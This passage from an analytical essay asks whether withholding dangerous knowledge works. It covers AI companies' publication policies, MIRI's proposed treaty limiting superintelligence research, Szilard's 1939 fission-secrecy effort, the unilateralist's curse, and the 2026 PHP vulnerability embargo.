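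Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, though it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it removes confidential details but doesn't want to approve whole reports, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts. The companies openly gave a commercial reason for secrecy rather than presenting it as a safety measure, but it affected the evaluators who could have told the public how dangerous the models were.

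A company makes money by hiding how it built a model and selling access to it, so profit doesn't always favour secrecy. Cases where safety and profit conflict are therefore the most informative. Anthropic gave up possible customers when it held back the first Claude. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 but described it in a paper, which did little to protect a trade secret. In 2026 researchers and other employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profit first and release unsafe models. Anthropic answered that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

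### MIRI's proposed agreement

The companies' rules bind only the companies that wrote them. If any developer could cause a catastrophe by building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, one careful company can't prevent it. Researchers on MIRI's governance team therefore drafted rules for whole countries in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They thought a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They want the United States and China to lead an agreement that nearly every other country would join.

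The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. These limits are strict, since developers had already trained about thirty models with more than 10^25 operations by 2025. Anyone with more computing power than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

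Limits on computing would soon fail without limits on research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations now would need only 10^22 in a little over four years (3^4.2 ≈ 100), and anyone could then train it without permission. Sixteen H100s at full speed would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations and about a week to perform 10^22. A single discovery can also save years of work. For example, the design Google published in 2017 cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

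An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Under this draft, an international agency would sort restricted research into work it monitors and work it bans. Governments would have to prevent banned research within their borders, and could not teach or publish it themselves. They would also have to set up a secure way for people to report forbidden discoveries made by accident.

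Scher and colleagues think enforcement is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Inspectors could interview them, and governments would protect whistleblowers. The book's draft would also let officials monitor where former AI researchers live and work. Countries outside the agreement would face export controls and sanctions. As a last resort, members could use cyberattacks or military force against facilities developing superintelligence.

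The book's draft has a council of fifteen countries that usually decides by majority vote. Under the later agreement, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains, the United States and China would initially run the council alone, and both would have to consent to its decisions. Other members would be bound by limits they had no vote on.

The agreement has no end date and might last for decades. The AI Futures Project, another nonprofit, has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

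### Science and free speech

Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They want a narrow ban that permits specialised systems such as self-driving cars. But the boundary between banned and permitted work is hard to define, and one of the people behind the proposal admitted online that they didn't yet have good answers about the research ban's details.

The book's draft restricts research into approaches to AI other than machine learning. This rule or a related one would probably have covered MIRI's own secret search for an alternative to gradient descent. Officials would then have had to decide whether to monitor or ban a project meant to make AI easier to understand.

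MIRI's precedent for controlling ideas is the American "born secret" doctrine, from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Under this doctrine, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Courts have never fully tested the doctrine against the constitutional right to free speech. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case as moot before the Supreme Court could rule.

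A ban on AI research would restrict many more people's speech than secrecy about hydrogen bombs does. Few civilians need to discuss the design of such a bomb, whereas universities all over the world teach machine learning. A lecturer could safely explain public methods, but might break the law by suggesting an improvement to them.

Governments could also abuse the power to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues accept this but reply that the alternative is worse, because without an agreement perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. This is a strong reply for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone who doubts it is coming would be accepting definite surveillance for a speculative benefit.

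### Merlin's rule and MIRI's

MIRI takes its precedents from arms control, but its agreement is the closest real counterpart to the Interdict of Merlin. Both are supposed to bind everyone, including people who disagree. The Interdict enforces itself, but a programmer who reads a forbidden paper can still understand it, so MIRI's agreement would depend on people catching violations. MIRI admits that a government might still run a secret project.

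The Interdict forbids much less, since it leaves wizards free to discover and teach powerful spells. Merlin wanted to slow the spread of dangerous magic and could tolerate a few people having it. MIRI thinks the first superintelligence could kill everyone, so a rule that only slowed the spread of methods for building one would come too late.

MIRI's agreement would also be easier to change than Merlin's rule, which allows no exceptions. MIRI suggests conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as several years of success in solving alignment problems, and a country could withdraw with twelve months' notice. In an emergency, the head of the technical body, acting alone, could change the most important limits for up to thirty days. That would help if a discovery suddenly made the existing limits too loose, but it relies on the official's judgement, and Merlin refused to rely on anyone's judgement.

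## Does withholding dangerous knowledge work? Historical cases and models

Nobody has tried an agreement like MIRI's, but in 1939 a few physicists tried to get every laboratory outside the dictatorships to stop publishing research that could lead to an atomic bomb. The historian of physics Spencer Weart reconstructed the attempt from letters, cables and interviews in *Scientists with a secret* (1976).

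### Szilard's pact

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking about an atomic bomb since 1933. If a neutron could make an atomic nucleus give off two more neutrons, those could do the same to other nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction would release enormous energy. Szilard patented the idea, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and in 1935 proposed that physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his mechanism wouldn't work, and they were right. They also suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent.

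In January 1939 Szilard learned that neutrons can split uranium nuclei, a process called fission. If fission released enough new neutrons, uranium could sustain a chain reaction. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission research secret, and Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" As Szilard later told it, Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about ten per cent and called that remote. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that ten per cent isn't remote if you may die of it. Szilard thought they were both trying to be cautious, Fermi by playing down the possibility and he himself by assuming the worst.

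Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival team in Paris. He said he might send a cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission research and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so the French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. They finished writing up their results on the day German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, argued against publishing. Fermi believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to accept the majority's decision and asked the journal to hold the papers. Then news of the French paper arrived, and Fermi thought there was no longer any secret to keep. Szilard answered that nobody had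 yet published the crucial figure, the number of neutrons per fission. They left the decision to George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia.

While Pegram deliberated, Szilard's friends put together most of an agreement. Scientists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, and a group in Washington promised to hold back its results. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he went along with the plan.

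Joliot refused. His team cabled that the proposal was very reasonable but too late, because the American press had already reported the Washington group's discovery of neutrons. That group had found only the few, harmless neutrons that appear seconds after fission. Szilard explained this, and Joliot replied that he would publish anyway. He disliked secrecy on principle and thought a bomb was many years away. He also feared losing funding for nuclear power research if someone else published first, and he couldn't believe that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees. Weart thinks the French might have taken the proposal more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

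Pegram then decided that secrecy was hopeless, partly because of a misunderstanding, according to Szilard. Rabi had found that a physicist in Illinois knew about the Columbia results, and he concluded that they had already spread. But Szilard himself had told that physicist, after getting a promise of silence.

In April, Joliot's team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Germany wrote to the education ministry and the War Office, and a British physicist decided to warn his government. Both governments then supported research.

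Joliot's team believed that laboratories everywhere were working on the question, so somebody was bound to publish. According to Weart, only one other group was doing a similar experiment, the group at Columbia that had offered to wait.

### The graphite measurement

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans carried on. Szilard wrote a paper on how to build a reactor and asked the journal not to print it yet. He and Albert Einstein let the American government know that the paper would appear if officials took no interest in the work. In April 1940 Szilard asked a government committee to do something about secrecy, and an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

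The kind of reactor Szilard had in mind needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. That spring Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite, a cheap form of carbon, would work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd, but this time Pegram agreed with Szilard, and Fermi kept quiet.

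In Germany, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made their own measurement and reported in January 1941 that carbon absorbed far more neutrons than it really does. The German project gave up on carbon and turned to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, but it never obtained enough.

Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element, later called plutonium, that could undergo fission. Turner hadn't realised that he was describing the easiest route to a bomb. Two physicists at Berkeley hadn't seen the connection either. They published the first step of the process in June 1940, and scientists as far away as Britain protested.

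Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then wrote to journal editors and proposed that his committee read all papers on fission before publication. The journals would eventually publish any papers it held back, with their original dates. The editors agreed, and within a few weeks the physicists were censoring all American fission research without government help. The fall of France had changed many minds. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

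### How much did secrecy achieve?

Weart writes that publishing the graphite figure "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. Secrecy didn't cause the German error, but a published figure from Fermi would probably have led somebody to check it.

Some historians doubt that the error was decisive. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, traced the problem to impurities in the carbon, and army officials apparently still preferred heavy water because they thought sufficiently pure graphite would be too expensive. Germany also never spent nearly as much as the United States did on its bomb, so even a working reactor would have left it far from a weapon.

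The silence also had a downside. Members of Joliot's team escaped to England when France fell and brought their preference for heavy water with them. The British followed their lead and regarded carbon as an unlikely choice. Fermi's figure could have led the French and the British, as well as the Germans, to reconsider carbon. Still, this was a minor drawback of a reasonable precaution against a government already at war.

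The graphite figure was unusually well suited to secrecy because it was a single number that was hard to measure, and the very few people who knew it all feared the same enemy. MIRI's researchers, by contrast, were trying to keep a way of thinking secret for as long as the danger lasted, with no particular adversary in mind.

After the war, many of the scientists who had built the bomb argued that there was no secret to keep. Physicists in other countries could do the same experiments and get the same results, and Hiroshima had already revealed the most useful fact, that a bomb was possible. These scientists wanted international control of atomic energy because they expected an American monopoly to last only a few years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

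Weart's list of the discoveries behind the atomic bomb shows that no single finding explained how to make one, and that scientists had published about half of the main ones by the spring of 1939. Groups in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union had independently concluded that a reactor could work. But Soviet spies also stole American designs, which would have been pointless if the details had been worthless. Secrecy may have delayed other countries' bombs after the war, but it couldn't preserve the American monopoly.

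### The unilateralist's curse

Joliot could defeat the whole plan because secrecy failed if even one team published. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem. Suppose that several people know something dangerous and all want what is best for everyone. Each estimates the net benefit of releasing it, and some estimates will be too high. If any of them can release it alone, it will come out whenever the most optimistic person favors release, even if everyone else is against it.

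If each of N people independently has a 10% chance of releasing a piece of dangerous knowledge, the chance that nobody does is 0.9^N, so the chance that somebody does is 1 − 0.9^N. Even though each person's chance stays the same, the overall chance rises from 10% for one person to about 41% for five and about 88% for twenty.

Their own example of the curse also comes from 1939. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised that fission could lead to a bomb and decided to tell no one, but he changed his mind when war broke out and told colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues say this triggered the British bomb project, though Weart traces official British research to Joliot's paper. Rotblat later thought he had overestimated the German threat.

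The curse is a reason to take the decision away from individuals. Merlin's Interdict does this by letting wizards teach a powerful spell but not publish it, so a wizard with bad judgement can pass the spell to a few pupils but not to every reader in the world. But any rule that prevents harmful releases can also block useful ones. The table compares four rules for five people, each of whom has a 10% chance of misjudging whether a release would be good or bad.

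| Rule | Chance of releasing something harmful | Chance of releasing something useful |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may release it | 41% | Nearly 100% |
| A majority must agree | 0.9% | 99% |
| Everyone must agree | 0.001% | 59% |
| Nobody may ever release it | 0% | 0% |

The choice between a ban and private discretion depends on the stakes. Suppose a harmful release would do ten times as much damage as a useful one would do good. If the knowledge has more than about a 20% chance of being harmful, a permanent ban is better than letting each of the five decide alone. With twenty people, the threshold falls to about 10%. But a ban is better than a majority vote of the five only if that chance exceeds about 92%. The curse is a good argument against private discretion, but a much weaker one for a rule as rigid as Merlin's.

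Requiring everyone's consent, as Conjecture does for its secret projects, creates the opposite problem, because one pessimist can block something valuable. Bostrom and colleagues count this as a form of the unilateralist's curse too.

A vote works only if the people who know the secret can find one another and will respect the result. Fermi respected it in March 1939, when he agreed to delay publication though he thought secrecy was wrong. Bostrom and colleagues recommend this attitude under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". But Joliot was in Paris and had no part in the vote. Someone who can't consult the others can at least demand a stronger case for release when many people could act. In one version of the model, four people who can't communicate should each act only if they estimate a benefit at least as large as their typical error.

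The figures also assume that people make independent mistakes. If all five have read the same persuasive but faulty argument, they may all be wrong, and voting won't help. A close-knit community in which everyone trusts the same few thinkers gets less protection from a vote than the table suggests.

A more serious objection is that, historically, people who defied their contemporaries have often done a great deal of good. Bostrom and colleagues admit this, and a forum post called *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses the admission to argue against them. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues respond that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scholars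 of the past were often too deferential, so a push towards acting alone may have corrected for that. This is plausible, but it means that the curse can't settle a case by itself. If a field already punishes dissent, more conformity could make its decisions worse.

### Biologists who spoke up

Biologists have sometimes dealt with a danger by announcing it. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss whether it was safe. Bostrom and colleagues use this as an example of a group that avoided the unilateralist's curse. The pause lasted until February 1975, when scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

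In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things. They wrote that mirror bacteria could be extremely dangerous, recommended that nobody create them, and asked funders not to support the attempt. The group thought success was probably at least a decade away. Some of the scientists had previously hoped to make such cells themselves.

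The warning about mirror bacteria was an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense, because it showed anyone with bad intentions what to aim for. But scientists who didn't know about the danger might have created the bacteria for good reasons, and a secret agreement among 38 people couldn't have stopped them. Mirror bacteria were also at least ten years away, so the warning was more useful to governments and funders than to an attacker.

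Szilard couldn't have issued a similar public warning about uranium bombs, because it would have given Hitler's government the idea. He feared an enemy who would want the weapon, whereas hardly anyone would want an organism that could kill its makers along with everybody else. MIRI believes that superintelligence is dangerous to its makers too, which makes public warnings a natural strategy, but many developers want the technology and don't believe it would kill them.

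### Attackers and defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), the Oxford researchers Shevlane and Dafoe proposed a more general way to decide what to publish, which is to ask whether a publication would help people trying to cause harm more than it would help people trying to prevent it.

How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. It helps people most in a "Goldilocks zone", where they are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. The German physicists of 1940 were in this zone for graphite, because they could have used the right figure but failed to measure it themselves.

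Defenders benefit if they didn't already know about the threat, a good defence exists and they can get it to everyone who needs it. These conditions vary widely between fields.

| Knowledge | What defenders can do with it |
|---|---|
| A flaw in software | Write a fix, often within weeks, and send it out over the internet |
| A weakness in master-key systems | Replace the locks, one building at a time |
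| How to enrich uranium | Very little, since it doesn't help anyone build a better shelter |
| How to make AI imitate a person's voice | Persuade people not to trust voices they know |

Shevlane and Dafoe noticed that AI researchers had borrowed many of their arguments for openness from computer security, where publication often helps defenders. One of the students who replicated GPT-2 objected to OpenAI's delay of several months because security researchers often wait only about a month. The comparison is misleading if no fix is coming. Criminals had already used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no software update can change how people recognise one another. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

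They also rejected the excuse that somebody else will publish soon. If every researcher reasons this way, everyone publishes, including those who would have preferred that nobody did. They thought a researcher should ask what the whole field ought to do. Joliot's team reasoned that others would soon publish, and it was also mistaken about how many rivals it had.

The framework leaves out the ordinary benefits of science, so a discovery that slightly helps attackers may still be well worth publishing. It also deals mainly with deliberate misuse, while MIRI was more afraid of well-meaning developers losing control. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest in an appendix that the framework can be applied to careless users instead of attackers. For alignment research, the question then becomes whether an idea would help people make AI safe sooner than it would help others make it powerful. That is a better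 question than whether the idea is dangerous, but Soares couldn't answer it in 2018.

### When machines can find the secret

In computer security, researchers usually keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready and then publish both. In October 2026 they tried this with two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. An attacker could use the flaws to run programs on other people's servers.

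Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reported that an audit in 2024 had already found signs of one of the flaws. PHP's security team couldn't agree on a fix, because every option risked breaking existing software or causing some other problem. Nobody knew of a way to take over a server with the flaw, so the work stalled repeatedly. Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*, reported that the PHP Foundation, which supports the language, afterwards asked companies that rely on it to pay for more security work.

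Then AI code-review tools became much better. On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif reported both flaws, and it became clear how serious they were. OpenAI and the security firms Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own audits. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that Calif had used a programme that gave open-source projects access to OpenAI's restricted security models. The companies kept the flaws secret because such models could quickly turn a published flaw into a working attack.

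The secret held for about ten weeks but leaked just before the release. Rumours appeared on social media two days before the release, and the developers brought it forward by a day. Calif accidentally published a video of its attack, and copies circulated after it deleted the original. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* describes someone who revealed the news without knowing about the restrictions. Chainguard, a software distributor that had received the fix in advance, released it early, so attackers could study it while most PHP users were still waiting for it.

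Chainguard's chief executive said reports of attacks justified going first. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argued that those reports didn't hold up and that the decision was wrong. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the fixes came out. If that is right, somebody outside the group had the secret before the rumours began.

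None of the known leaks required malice, and the unilateralist's curse applies to accidents too. If fifty organisations need advance warning and each has a 1% chance of accidentally leaking the information, the chance of at least one leak is about 40%.

Rediscovery makes the problem worse, because it can happen even if everybody who knows the secret keeps quiet. Suppose that anyone who searches for a particular flaw has a 1% chance of finding it each month. The secret has even odds of lasting nearly six years with one searcher, but only about six weeks with fifty. AI lets more people search and improves each person's chances.

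Keeping a vulnerability secret for a short time can still be worthwhile. The PHP developers used their ten weeks to write and test fixes, when there had been none in the previous two years. But even in a field where defence is comparatively easy, fixes don't reach everyone. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive one, and Greig cites a count of at least 758,000 internet addresses running versions of PHP that no longer get updates. Disclosure helped attackers target those systems without giving their owners a fix.

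An AI laboratory that withholds a discovery faces the same pressure if its competitors also use AI to do research. Soares thought in 2018 that it could take five or ten years to see where an idea leads, but a competitor's AI might find it well before then. Ideas about AI may be harder to find than software flaws, though, because a program can test a suspected flaw in seconds, while testing a new way to train a large model can take weeks and cost millions of dollars. Secrecy should therefore last longest for ideas that are slow and expensive to test, and probably not long for ideas that any competitor can check quickly and cheaply.
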